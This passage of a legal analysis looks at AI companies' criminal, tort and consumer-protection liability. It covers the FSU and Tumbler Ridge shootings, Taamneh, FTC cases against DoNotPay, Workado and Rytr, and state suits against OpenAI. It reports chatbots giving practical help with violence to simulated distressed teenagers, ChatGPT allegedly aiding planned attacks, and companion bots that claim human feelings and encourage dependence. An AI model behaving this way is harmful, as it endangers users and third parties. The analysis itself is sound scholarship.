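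OpenAI denied wrongdoing and said that ChatGPT had given factual answers available from public sources, PBS reported. In court, it argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). Other victims have sued OpenAI. In *Askins v. OpenAI Foundation*, Madison Askins is also suing its chief executive, Sam Altman. Reese Gourley, a survivor, filed suit in August (Cross, 2026, *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI*).

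A criminal case in Florida would have to meet a higher standard. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026), Uthmeier said that if ChatGPT were a person, "it would be facing charges for murder". He relies on the state's rule on principals, but Florida's standard jury instruction on that rule requires that the defendant consciously intended the crime to take place and said or did something meant to help it. A librarian who answered Ikner's questions without guessing their purpose would not be guilty. Since ChatGPT is not a person, the prosecutor would have to show that someone at OpenAI had the required intent.

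The office used its subpoena to look for such people. Besides policies on threats, it demanded organisation charts for three dates and a list of all employees within ChatGPT. Uthmeier told reporters he would examine "who knew what, designed what or should have done more", according to Fox Business' *Florida launches criminal probe into whether chatbot aided suspect*. Failing to do more suggests negligence, which does not make anyone a principal to murder. Florida punishes a killing by "culpable negligence" as manslaughter, which requires reckless disregard for life but no knowledge of a particular plan. A prosecutor might find that easier to argue, though he would still have to show that OpenAI's recklessness caused the deaths.

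By September 2026, with the investigation still open, Uthmeier wanted a new law imposing criminal penalties on corporations whose chatbots engage in criminal activity, and he was still asking how much executives had known, News From The States reported. CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies* reported that his proposal would make a company liable if it owns, controls or distributes an AI product that takes part in a crime. Prosecutors would then largely not need to find a guilty employee. The proposal suggests that Uthmeier sees the difficulty of using the existing offence, though it does not prove that the offence fails. His civil suit also accuses OpenAI of aiding and abetting mass shooters, as WNYC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses* reported.

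### Tumbler Ridge

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge and then herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account the previous June, after software that scans for misuse detected it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). IBTimes UK reported that she had spent several days describing scenarios of gun violence and that the software had sent the messages to human reviewers. Several reviewers had assessed them.

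Accounts differ on what OpenAI employees concluded about the posts, and the difference matters for the company's mental state. The *Wall Street Journal*, as relayed by Israel National News, reported that employees disagreed about whether the posts pointed to a real threat. Company leaders then decided that the posts did not meet OpenAI's threshold for calling the police, an imminent risk of serious harm. The plaintiffs describe something closer to consensus. One suit alleges that about a dozen employees saw an imminent risk of serious harm and that leaders rejected their advice, according to Courthouse News. If the plaintiffs are right, the company knew of a threat and chose not to report it, whereas in the *Journal*'s account it considered a possible threat and discounted it, perhaps wrongly.

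The families' allegations have become more specific with each round of suits. In March, a wounded girl's parents alleged that OpenAI knew the shooter was planning a mass attack, Fortune (2026) reported. In April, other plaintiffs accused the company of negligence for not reporting an account it had flagged for "gun violence activity and planning", according to Michigan Public's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026). Plaintiffs who sued around the start of September allege that OpenAI's investigators found "a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended alerting the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. They say the global affairs team, which handles public relations and policy, overruled the investigators, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). Emails from that June would be more useful for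 settling what OpenAI knew than any doctrine of corporate knowledge.

Even if OpenAI knew of a plan in June, a criminal case would be weak. It responded by closing Van Rootselaar's account, which is the opposite of assisting her. She opened a second account and, the plaintiffs say, went on planning with ChatGPT. OpenAI says it did not discover that account until after the shooting. The Fourth Circuit reads section 842(p) to require knowledge at the moment of teaching, so a prosecutor would have to connect what reviewers knew about a banned user in June with answers ChatGPT later gave to an account nobody had linked to her. The section also does not cover ordinary guns, and American law seldom punishes someone merely for failing to tell the police about another person's plan.

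Negligence does not require proof that OpenAI knew or intended what the user planned. The families have to persuade a court that OpenAI owed the victims a duty and that a reasonable company would have called the police. OpenAI's own threshold for reporting does not set the legal standard. The company has since said it would report such an account under revised criteria, and in April Altman apologised to the town for not alerting the police.

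### Aiding and abetting after *Taamneh*

A company that knows about a crime and provides something useful to the criminal may still not be aiding and abetting. The leading case is *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). An Islamic State gunman killed 39 people in an Istanbul nightclub, and the family of one victim, Nawras Alassaf, sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a federal terrorism statute. The family said the companies had known for years that Islamic State recruited and raised money on their services and had not done enough to remove the group.

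The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim in *Taamneh*. It started from *Halberstam v. Welch* (1983), where a court held a burglar's partner liable for a murder he committed during a break-in. She had kept his books and helped dispose of the proceeds for years. Under *Halberstam*, the person helped must commit a wrong, and the helper must be generally aware of playing a part in illegal activity and must knowingly give substantial assistance. The Court read these requirements to mean that the helper must consciously and culpably participate in someone else's wrong. The platforms had offered Islamic State the same service as everybody else, and their recommendation software had matched users with content regardless of what it was. The Court called the relationship "arm's length, passive, and largely indifferent". Because the companies had no separate legal duty to remove the terrorists,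 failing to do so did not count as helping them.

*Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025) applied much the same reasoning to goods. Mexico accused American gun makers of knowingly supplying dealers who sold to traffickers for drug cartels. The Court, again unanimous, noted that Mexico had not identified particular illegal sales that the makers had assisted, so Mexico had to show that the makers took part in the illegal trade in some pervasive way. Mexico could not rely only on the makers knowing that some dealers broke the law and continuing to sell to dealers generally.

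In March 2026, the Supreme Court decided *Cox v. Sony*. Record companies had sent Cox, an internet provider, many notices identifying accounts that pirated music, and Cox had kept many of those customers online. A jury had awarded the record companies $1 billion. The Court held that a provider is liable for its customers' copyright infringement only if it intends its service to be used for infringement, which a plaintiff can show by proving that the provider encouraged infringement or tailored the service to it. Continuing to serve known infringers was not enough. Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority had narrowed the law unnecessarily. *Cox* interprets copyright law and does not control criminal or terrorism cases, but it suggests that a company can be warned about a specific account and still lack the intent to help the user break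 the law.

Across these cases, a general-purpose service usually avoids liability because it treats criminals like everyone else, crime is a tiny part of what it is used for, and its fault, if any, lies in failing to stop misuse. An AI company can make the same arguments about a chatbot.

The comparison is imperfect because Twitter carried messages that Islamic State had written, while ChatGPT composes its own answers to what each user types. The Court also said in *Taamneh* that the looser the link between the help and the attack, the more it would demand proof of intentional aid. A reply that a gunman uses an hour later has a much tighter link than a recruitment video. The Court left open liability for suppliers who provide routine services in an unusual way, or who sell something so dangerous that selling it to a terrorist group could be aiding an attack. It cited an old case about a drug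 company that had kept mailing a doctor far more morphine than any practice could need. A plaintiff could rely on these passages but would still have to show that the help was knowing, which again raises the question of whether anybody at the company was aware of the user.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in 2025 refused to dismiss a claim that Google had aided and abetted wrongdoing by the maker of Character.AI. The plaintiff's 14-year-old son had killed himself after using the chatbot. Google allegedly knew the product was dangerous, and the claim did not depend on whether it knew the user's plans. Plaintiffs can prove knowledge of a product's dangers more easily than knowledge of a user's plans, because companies often have documents about those dangers.

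### Tests and press reports as notice

Outside groups have also told companies what their chatbots will do. In March 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, and CNN published a test of ten chatbots: ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Copilot, Meta AI, DeepSeek, Perplexity, Snapchat's My AI, Character.AI and Replika. Researchers posed as teenage boys in 18 scenarios, half set in the United States and half in Ireland, including school shootings, political assassinations and bombings. In each conversation, the supposed boy showed signs of distress and an interest in violence before asking for practical help.

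Eight of the ten chatbots usually gave the help requested. Perplexity assisted in every response and Meta AI in 97%, while Claude refused 68% of the time and My AI 54%. On average, the chatbots helped in about three-quarters of responses and discouraged violence in 12%. Meta said it had fixed the problem. Google and OpenAI said they had since introduced newer models, Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's safety features, and Character.AI pointed to its disclaimers that its characters are fictional.

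The researchers counted as assistance some information that anyone could find on a map or a public website, so the percentages do not measure how much more dangerous a chatbot makes an attacker. But they are relevant to "reason to know", because the simulated users had given the chatbots grounds for alarm before asking. CNN and the Center published the test after both the Florida and the Tumbler Ridge shootings, so it cannot show what OpenAI knew before either of them. After the next attack, a company will find it harder to say that nobody could have foreseen such a use, but the test would not show that the company knew about a particular attacker.

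Reports about biological weapons have the same legal effect, but they also leave doubt about whether the chatbots' answers are useful. The *New York Times* reported in 2026 that chatbots had given alarming advice about biological weapons to scientists who were testing them. One of the scientists was David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist whom an AI company had hired to test its model before release. Companies replied that plausible text falls far short of giving someone the ability to cause harm.

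Some experiments support the companies. RAND, a research organisation, found in 2024 that teams planning a simulated biological attack did no better with a chatbot than with the internet alone. In a trial that the research group Active Site published in 2026, 153 novices spent eight weeks on ordinary virology laboratory tasks. About 5% of those with AI help completed the core series of tasks, compared with about 7% of those with only the internet. But the trial used models from mid-2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since. In a 2025 test of laboratory troubleshooting by the biosecurity group SecureBio, an OpenAI model had already outscored 94% of expert virologists.

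Whether an answer actually helped the user matters more in some claims than in others. A plaintiff alleging negligence must show that the answer contributed to the injury, and *Taamneh* requires substantial assistance, but Section 842(p) requires neither. If Kim warned xAI about weapons from inside the company, as he alleges, his warnings would be better evidence of what xAI knew about Grok than any newspaper article, though they would not show that anyone there knew of a user who meant to build a weapon.

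## When is a model's output, or a claim about the model, deceptive or unfair?

A company that makes false or untested promises about its model breaks federal consumer law, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has readily obtained settlements over such promises. A chatbot's wrong answers are harder to fit under that law because nobody at the company chose the words. In 2024 the FTC held that a toolmaker could be liable when customers use its model to deceive other people, but it reversed that position a year later.

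Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. It has no general mental-state requirement of the kind that makes the weapons statutes hard to use against AI companies. The FTC can win a deception case without showing that anyone meant to mislead or knew a claim was false. Only the FTC can enforce section 5, but many state consumer protection statutes borrow its wording.

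### What the FTC has to prove

In a letter to Congress that lawyers still treat as the standard account, the FTC (1983) defined deception as a material representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances. Material means likely to affect what the consumer chooses or does about a product. The FTC doesn't have to show that anyone was actually misled.

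The word "reasonably" excludes odd misreadings. A few people may think that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark, but an American baker who sells it under that name is not legally deceiving them. If a seller targets a particular group, such as children or the terminally ill, the FTC considers how an ordinary member of that group would understand the message. Materiality is rarely hard to show in advertising cases. The FTC presumes that express claims matter to buyers, because a business would be unlikely to make them otherwise, and it presumes the same of claims about safety, cost and how well a product works.

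A practice can be unfair without misleading anyone. Under 15 U.S.C. § 45(n), added in 1994, it must cause or be likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. The wording comes from a 1980 letter in which the FTC explained that substantial injury usually means lost money, but can also mean a health or safety risk, or a small harm to a great many people. Speculative harm does not count, and emotional distress ordinarily does not either. The FTC would not ban an advertisement merely because it offended some viewers. Grok's praise of Hitler in 2025, though repellent, would probably not be an unfair practice either.

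The FTC did not expect buyers to hire an expert to test a product first, even though they could avoid almost any injury that way. When it weighs a practice's harms against its benefits, it also counts the drawbacks of a remedy, including weaker incentives to innovate, an argument AI companies often make.

### One product and three possible falsehoods

A hypothetical firm sells a chatbot that answers questions about medicines. The firm promises on its website that the chatbot detects dangerous combinations as reliably as a pharmacist, but nobody there has tested this. The chatbot tells a woman that two of her medicines are safe together, and she ends up in hospital. A vitamin seller uses the same chatbot to write 500 reviews by patients who don't exist, and posts them all.

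| | Deception | Unfairness |
|---|---|---|
| The firm's promise about the chatbot | Almost certainly: an express claim about health, with no evidence behind it | Possible, but deception is easier to prove |
| The chatbot's answer to the woman | Unsettled: is the answer the firm's own statement? A claim about missing warnings is stronger | Arguable: the injury is substantial, but the firm will say she could have checked and that the product does more good than harm |
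| The vitamin seller's reviews | The seller is liable. The firm is liable if it knew or had reason to know what he was doing | The seller's conduct qualifies. The FTC now says that a tool with honest uses does not, without proof of likely injury and a weighing of benefits |

A firm could face all of these claims at once, and lawyers and journalists often group them together as "AI deception". But proving that the firm lied on its website does not show whether the model's answer was unlawful.

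### Promises about the model

DoNotPay advertised its subscription service as "the world's first robot lawyer". In September 2024 the FTC accused it of never testing whether the service performed at the level of a human lawyer, and of hiring no lawyers to check its legal features. The FTC (2025) approved a final order on January 16, 2025, that required DoNotPay to pay $193,000, tell people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023 about the settlement, and stop comparing its service to a real lawyer without sufficient evidence. DoNotPay neither admitted nor denied the allegations, according to the ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*.

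Workado advertised that its detector could tell whether a person or an AI had written a text with 98 percent accuracy. In April 2025, the FTC alleged that independent testing had found 53 percent accuracy on general-purpose writing. Random guessing would get about half right on an even mix of human and AI text. According to the FTC, the developers had trained or tuned the underlying model to classify only academic writing. Workado also settled. The FTC finalised an order that requires evidence for future accuracy claims, emails to customers and several years of compliance reports, and it announced no payment. Breaking the order could cost Workado up to $53,088 per violation.

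Neither company had to defend its claims before a judge, but the legal theory is conventional. An advertiser needs evidence for a factual claim before making it, and a company that has run no tests has none. The FTC treated the claims about the robot lawyer much as it would have treated exaggerated claims about a diet pill, and did not have to decide how the law classifies a model's output.

Vague claims are harder to challenge than specific ones. The FTC generally ignores puffery, the obvious exaggeration that ordinary buyers don't take seriously, and "the smartest chatbot ever made" probably counts. But it once rejected a puffery defence for a television antenna sold as an "electronic miracle", because the phrase lent weight to the seller's other inflated claims. "Safe" and "unbiased", the assurances that Devin Kim attributes to xAI, are more specific than "electronic miracle" but less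 specific than a figure like 98 percent. A company will argue that no reasonable person thinks any chatbot is perfectly safe. That argument is weaker if the company has published test results or described specific safeguards, because a reader can then take "safe" as a summary of those facts.

### Rytr and the means to deceive

Rytr sold an AI writing assistant with 43 kinds of template, one of which wrote reviews and testimonials. The FTC's *Complaint* of September 2024 describes a session in which a user entered only "this product" and "dog shampoo". The service produced a review written as if by a delighted dog owner whose pet now smelled better, shed less and had a shinier coat, though the user had supplied none of these details.

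Rytr's records showed that 24 subscribers had each used the template to generate more than 10,000 reviews. One generated over 39,200 for "replica" designer handbags and watches in December 2022, an average of nearly one a minute. Another generated more than 83,000 for packing and moving services.

The FTC accused Rytr of giving others the tools to deceive the public, not of lying to its own customers. Under this theory, called "means and instrumentalities", a business that supplies such tools can itself violate section 5. The theory goes back to *FTC v. Winsted Hosiery* (1922), in which a manufacturer sold clothing falsely labelled as wool. The manufacturer argued that it had deceived nobody because the shops knew the labels were wrong, but the Supreme Court held it responsible because shoppers did not know. In a second count, the FTC alleged that Rytr's review service was unfair because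 it was likely to flood the market with fake reviews and had little or no legitimate use. Rytr settled and agreed not to offer any review-writing service.

Two of the five commissioners dissented. The *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) argued that the courts had limited the theory to products that are deceptive in themselves or useful only for breaking the law, and to misleading sales material that others pass on. Rytr's tool could also help a customer write an honest review. Ferguson wrote that when a product has both lawful and unlawful uses, the FTC must show that the supplier knew or had reason to know that the particular customer would break the law. Otherwise, he argued, it could prosecute the makers of pencils and word processors. He relied on *Waltham Watch v. FTC* (1963), in which a clockmaker had licensed its famous name to a company that it knew was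 misleading buyers.

Melissa Holyoak objected to the unfairness count in her *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2024). She pointed out that the FTC had no evidence that anybody had posted a review written with Rytr, so the injury was speculative. She also thought that invented details might be useful. For example, a draft that mentions shedding may remind a dog owner that her own dog's shedding has got worse, and she may say so in her review.

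That seems a generous account of 39,200 handbag reviews, but the gap in the evidence did matter. The FTC had Rytr's usage records and could have charged Rytr with continuing to serve specific subscribers whose conduct pointed to fraud. It instead sought to ban the whole feature, which meant arguing that the feature had almost no honest use. Ferguson conceded that he might have supported the complaint if that were true. The law firm Kelley Drye, in *Amidst AI Crackdown Hype, FTC Stakes Out Aggressive New Position on Unfairness*, thought that holding a company directly liable for what third parties might do was more novel than the case's AI element.

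Ferguson later became chairman. On December 22, 2025, he and Mark Meador, by then the only commissioners voting, set the order aside with Rytr's consent. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* largely follows the two dissents. The commissioners wrote that the complaint never alleged that Rytr knew or should have known that customers were using the reviews to deceive, and that the closest it came to showing knowledge was its count of reviews. They also gave a policy reason, which was that the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had told the FTC to review its past orders and seek to undo any that "unduly burden AI innovation". According to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*, this was the first time the FTC had acted on that instruction.

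No court ruled on the theory in 2024 or 2025, so a future commission could revive it. Even the current version would cover a toolmaker that keeps supplying a particular customer it has good reason to suspect. That is close to the "reason to know" standard in negligent entrustment, and account records like Rytr's would be the natural evidence. But the theory applies only if the customer is using the tool to violate section 5 by deceiving or unfairly injuring consumers, so it would not cover a chatbot's maker when a gunman asks the chatbot about ammunition.

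The FTC's change of position is narrower than the Rytr decision might suggest. Commissioners of both parties, including Ferguson, backed the case against DoNotPay. When the FTC announced the Rytr decision, it said it would still pursue anyone who uses AI to break the law or deceives consumers about what generative AI can do. For now, it has dropped the idea that a general tool is unlawful because some customers will abuse it. JD Supra's *FTC Dismissal of Settlement with AI Company Signals Shift in Enforcement Focus* describes the result as a shift in enforcement from toolmakers to the people who publish fake reviews. In December 2025, President Trump told the FTC's chairman to issue a policy statement on how section 5 applies to AI models, partly as a step towards preempting some state laws.

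### When the chatbot's answer is false

Developers use the term "hallucination" for a false answer that a model presents as fact. To treat one as a deceptive act, the FTC would first have to show that the company made the statement. Holyoak thought that Rytr had not made the statements in its draft reviews, since users picked the tone, decided whether a review was favourable and chose whether to post it. Her reasoning suggests that a company does make the statement when its chatbot answers a factual question. The woman who asked about her medicines didn't choose the answer or have a draft to correct, and she was the person it misled.

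In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot wrongly told a man whose grandmother had died that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument and ordered the airline to pay him about C$812. Nobody at Air Canada had chosen the chatbot's words, but it was describing the airline's own fares to its own customer, much as a clerk would, and the claim was for negligent misrepresentation. A general-purpose chatbot mostly talks about things that its maker doesn't sell, so a tribunal could more easily see its answers as a product's output than as the maker's statements.

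The materiality requirement would exclude many hallucinations. If a chatbot gives the wrong year for a battle, the error is unlikely to change what anyone buys or does about a product, but a wrong answer about a medicine, a loan or a used car plainly can. One could argue more broadly that any wrong answer misleads the user about the chatbot itself, which is also a product. It is doubtful that one error could do that, but a pattern of errors that the company had concealed would be much stronger evidence.

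The FTC doesn't have to treat each answer as a statement, however. Section 5 also covers omissions and practices, and the 1983 letter lists the sale of systematically defective products without adequate disclosure among them. The FTC added that a seller implies that a product is fit for its purpose. The deceptive act would then be selling the medicine chatbot without telling buyers how often it goes wrong. People made that choice, so the FTC wouldn't need to decide who "said" the false sentence. This looks like the better route for a regulator, though it would do little for someone harmed by one rare error in a generally reliable product that the company had described candidly.

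Companies answer that they warn people, usually with a line near the text box saying that the chatbot can make mistakes. But under the FTC's general rules on disclaimers, fine print may not correct a misleading headline, because many people read only the headline, and a pro forma disclaimer may not cure a deceptive message. If a company's website promises a pharmacist's reliability, a line of grey text on the next screen won't correct that claim. An advertiser can break the law at the first contact even if the buyer learns the truth before paying.

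A company that hasn't made extravagant promises is in a better position. The FTC considers how clear a disclosure is and how familiar the public is with the product, and many users have already caught a chatbot in an error. But a general warning doesn't help users tell which answers are wrong, because false answers read as fluently as true ones. As models improve, people also have less reason to check.

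Whether a practice is unfair depends heavily on how the FTC describes it. If the practice is offering a chatbot to the public, its benefits are very large and will outweigh a good deal of harm. If the practice is releasing a medical chatbot without testing it on common drug combinations, the firm has to name a benefit of skipping the tests, and lower cost is probably the only one. A regulator with a sound case would therefore define the practice as narrowly as the facts allow.

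### Italy's answer on hallucination warnings

In 2025 Italy's competition authority, the AGCM, which also enforces consumer law, opened a case about hallucinations against the two Chinese companies behind the chatbot DeepSeek. ECC-Net Italia's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that the AGCM suspected an unfair commercial practice under articles 20 to 22 of the Italian Consumer Code. The communications regulator AGCOM, which gave an opinion on the case, recorded the allegation that DeepSeek had not warned users clearly, immediately and intelligibly enough that its models could hallucinate.

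According to Mondaq's *Transparency of information and generative artificial intelligence*, DeepSeek's notice told users that they were dealing with an AI and that its replies were "for reference only". The AGCM considered this inadequate. A reader could take "for reference only" as legal boilerplate and not learn that the chatbot might make things up.

Italy's competition authority, the AGCM, closed the case in December 2025 after accepting binding commitments from DeepSeek to improve its disclosures, according to Reuters' *Italy closes probe into DeepSeek after commitments to warn of AI 'hallucination'* (2026). In April 2026 it announced the outcome, along with similar commitments from the French company Mistral AI and from Scaleup, the Turkish operator of NOVA AI. The companies must put the new information on their websites and apps, including where users will see it before they buy or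 register, according to the AGCM's *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on “hallucination” risks*. Mistral AI pointed to a recommendation that users check answers on subjects such as health, law and tax, and consult professionals. The AGCM made no finding of infringement and imposed no fines, according to PPC Land's *Italy forces DeepSeek, Mistral and Nova AI to warn users about hallucinations* (2026). The Next Web's *Italy’s antitrust authority closes probes into DeepSeek, Mistral, and Nova AI* reports that the companies had 120 days to comply before they risked fines.

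The Italian authority thus treated hallucinations as a failure to inform, and it never had to decide whether a false answer is the company's own statement. This gave the authority a quick result that it could apply to three very different companies. But a company can keep these commitments with a model that hallucinates as often as before, as long as it tells people that the model hallucinates. A settlement also leaves open whether an Italian court would have found the old notice unlawful.

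### Companion chatbots

Some of the worst alleged harms involve no false statement. A companion chatbot, designed to act as a friend or partner, may encourage a lonely teenager to spend more and more time with it, and a warning about factual errors does not address that harm. On September 11, 2025, the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children and teenagers, how they make money from engagement, how they develop characters and what they tell parents.

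The FTC used section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it demand information for a study without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The answers could still support later cases, since they put on record what each company knew about the risks to its youngest users. Such studies can be slow. For example, the FTC sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and did not publish the staff report until September 2024.

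Deception would cover some of these claims. The FTC judges a message aimed at teenagers by its effect on an ordinary teenager, so a disclaimer that a character is fictional may not be enough if the character keeps insisting that it is real. Claims about emotional dependence would have to rest on unfairness, and the 1980 letter is an obstacle because emotional harm ordinarily doesn't qualify under it. The FTC left room for extreme cases with a clearly demonstrated tangible injury, and a suicide or a hospital admission is tangible. The FTC would still have to prove that the chatbot's design caused the injury, or made it likely, and that a 14-year-old could not reasonably have avoided it. The last point should be the easiest to prove. In 1973 the FTC secured a settlement from Philip Morris over free razor blades distributed in a way that let small children get hold of them, and the children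 were not expected to protect themselves.

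## How have state attorneys general used consumer protection statutes against chatbots?

State attorneys general accuse AI companies of lying about safety, as the FTC does, but also of running chatbots whose design and answers hurt people, a claim the FTC has mostly not brought. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, eight more states followed in October, and California sued in November. No court has yet decided whether OpenAI broke any of these states' consumer protection statutes.

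### What state law adds to the federal tests

Every state has a consumer protection statute, and many copy the wording of section 5 of the FTC Act. Florida's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act requires judges to give "great weight" to how the FTC and the federal courts read section 5, so Florida's test for deception is close to the federal one. A company can cite the FTC's recent retreat on AI toolmakers in a Florida court, though the judge doesn't have to follow it.

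Florida's definition of unfairness is broader than the federal one. The FTC once called a practice unfair if it offended public policy or was immoral, oppressive or unscrupulous. Congress wrote the narrower injury test into federal law in 1994, but Florida's Supreme Court was still quoting the old wording in 2003. A state appeals court used the injury test in 2014, and Florida's lawyers plead both tests against OpenAI. Under the old wording, a prosecutor could at least argue that Grok's praise of Hitler was an unfair practice because it was immoral. A judge would have little guidance in deciding that, which is one reason the federal test changed.

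Some states also ban unconscionable practices. Texas defines these as taking advantage of a consumer's lack of knowledge, ability, experience or capacity "to a grossly unfair degree", which could describe a companion chatbot that keeps a distressed child talking. Kentucky's statute limits "unfair" practices to unconscionable ones, so a design doesn't qualify just because it is harmful.

Most states let consumers sue as well. In Florida, a consumer who has lost money can recover the loss and lawyers' fees, and Texas and Massachusetts allow up to triple damages in some cases. These rules suit people who paid for a bad product, but Florida's act excludes claims for personal injury or death, so it does little for a bereaved family.

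State enforcers can also seek penalties for a first violation. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first breach of section 5, so Workado risks a penalty only if it breaks its order. Florida can seek up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. Its act counts a violation as wilful if the company "knew or should have known" that its conduct was unfair or deceptive, so the state doesn't have to prove that any employee actually knew.

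### How to count violations

Florida's maximum penalty is $10,000 per violation, so the total depends on how a court counts violations. If OpenAI published one false sentence about teenagers' safety on its website, a million Floridians read it, and those people then had 100 million chats, a court could count violations by statement, by reader or by chat. The maximum penalty would be $10,000, $10 billion or $1 trillion, respectively.

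Courts have usually chosen something in between. When South Carolina sued a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary over its marketing of the drug Risperdal, the trial judge counted 509,499 sample boxes with a misleading label, 7,184 letters to doctors and 36,372 follow-up sales calls. He penalized the boxes at a different rate from the letters and calls, for a total of $327 million. In 2015 the state's supreme court cut the total to about $124 million. In March 2026 a New Mexico jury imposed $375 million in penalties on Meta over the safety of children on its platforms. New Mexico allows at most $5,000 per violation, so the jurors must have counted at least 75,000 violations.

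Iowa's statute allows penalties of up to $40,000 per violation, but a company that repeats the same conduct to several people does not commit a separate violation each time. That rule works well for an advertisement, but a chatbot gives every user different words. Iowa could argue that each harmful answer is separate conduct, and OpenAI could reply that one design produced them all.

Judges can also set a rate far below the maximum, and the Constitution forbids excessive fines, so a trillion-dollar penalty is unrealistic. The uncertainty still helps the states in settlement talks, because a company can't easily calculate the worst case.

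### Florida's complaint against OpenAI

Florida sued five OpenAI companies and their chief executive, Sam Altman. The complaint opens with an image of OpenAI's safety claims, captioned "Not so." According to the Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices* (2026), four of the ten counts allege deceptive and unfair trade practices. Two allege negligence, two product liability, one fraudulent misrepresentation and one public nuisance, meaning a harm to the whole community.

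The six counts outside the consumer statute also have problems. For example, Florida's lawyers argue that ChatGPT's design is defective because OpenAI could have built it without its "harm-causing features" and could have listened to its own scientists' calls for more testing. Neither argument describes an alternative design, as OpenAI will probably point out.

In the four statutory counts, the Florida Attorney General's office accuses OpenAI of unfair practices, unconscionable practices, deceptive practices and breaches of children's privacy law. The last count rests on the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), a 1998 federal law that requires online services to notify parents and get their consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13. Breaking another law against unfair or deceptive practices also violates Florida's consumer protection act, so the state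 can use COPPA as the basis for this count. Florida alleges that ChatGPT starts collecting data before a user opens an account, that anyone can enter a false date of birth, and that tens of thousands of Floridians under 13 use it.

COPPA covers services aimed at children and operators with "actual knowledge" that they are collecting a child's data. Florida pleads actual knowledge on information and belief, citing widespread reporting about children's use of chatbots and research finding that 9% of eight- and nine-year-olds use them. OpenAI could know that figure without knowing that any particular user is nine. Chats in which children give their ages would be much better evidence, and discovery might well turn some up.

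Congress lets state attorneys general enforce COPPA directly, but only in federal court. Florida's lawyers say they are not using that power. They disclaim every federal claim and say they cite federal statutes only to show public policy and standards. A defendant can move a case to federal court if the plaintiff raises a federal claim, so the disclaimer was probably meant to keep the case in state court in Highlands County, where Florida filed it. OpenAI moved it anyway, and a federal judge sent it back. That is the only significant ruling so far, and it concerns which court hears the case.

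The unconscionability count doesn't fit well with the test Florida's lawyers use. That test comes from contract law and requires both a lack of meaningful choice and terms that unreasonably favour one side. The lack of choice is easy to argue, since OpenAI offers take-it-or-leave-it terms and children can't bargain. But the lawyers don't identify an unreasonably one-sided term. They argue that OpenAI misled people about safety and left out safety features, which largely repeats the other counts.

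Florida names Altman in every count except fraudulent misrepresentation. Florida courts and the FTC both hold that an executive can be personally liable for a company's deceptive practice if he took part in it, or if he knew about it and could control it. The most relevant allegation is that OpenAI cut months of safety testing to one week so it could launch GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, the day before a Google release in 2024, and that Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time. Florida also writes at length about his earlier companies and the OpenAI board's decision to fire him in 2023. That history may hurt his credibility, but it is weak evidence that OpenAI misled anyone in Florida.

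### Marketing, design and outputs

Florida lists ten unfair practices and five kinds of deceptive statement or omission. Some concern what OpenAI told the public, others concern how it built ChatGPT, and a few come close to covering ChatGPT's answers themselves.

| Florida's allegation | What it attacks | Hardest point for Florida |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI falsely assured the public that ChatGPT is safe | Marketing | Some of the assurances are vague enough to be puffery |
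| OpenAI falsely presented ChatGPT as capable of complex tasks | Marketing | ChatGPT can do many of these tasks, though not reliably |
| OpenAI falsely claimed to test ChatGPT's safety adequately | Marketing, with internal decisions as the evidence | Matching a public claim to a test that OpenAI skipped or cut short |
| Children can use ChatGPT without age verification or parental consent | Design | OpenAI says it now estimates users' ages |
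| Some features promote compulsive use | Design | Separating a compulsive feature from a useful one |
| ChatGPT presents itself as having human feelings | Design and outputs | Showing that a reasonable user believes it |
| Tips on eating disorders, self-harm and mass murder are readily available | Outputs, pleaded as design | Injuries to people who never used ChatGPT |

The marketing claims require the least new law. Florida cites advertisements that show ChatGPT helping to run a 2,000-acre farm and a family tamale business but don't mention that it makes mistakes. It also quotes Altman's description of GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". Florida contrasts this marketing with an international study, coordinated by the European Broadcasting Union and led by the BBC, which found a significant problem in about 45% of AI assistants' answers about the news. That average makes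 Florida's case look stronger than it is, because Google's Gemini had problems in 76% of its answers, more than twice the rate of the other assistants. Mistakes about the news are also weak evidence of how ChatGPT handles farm records.

OpenAI's post that ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default" is a better target than its statement that safety is core to its mission. A parent could rely on the post when deciding whether to allow ChatGPT at home, while few people choose a product because of a mission statement. The claim about testing may be stronger still. Florida says that OpenAI's preparedness team, which evaluates catastrophic risks, later described the GPT-4o tests as "squeezed". Emails and schedules could prove or disprove that without anyone having to decide whether a chatbot's words count as the company's.

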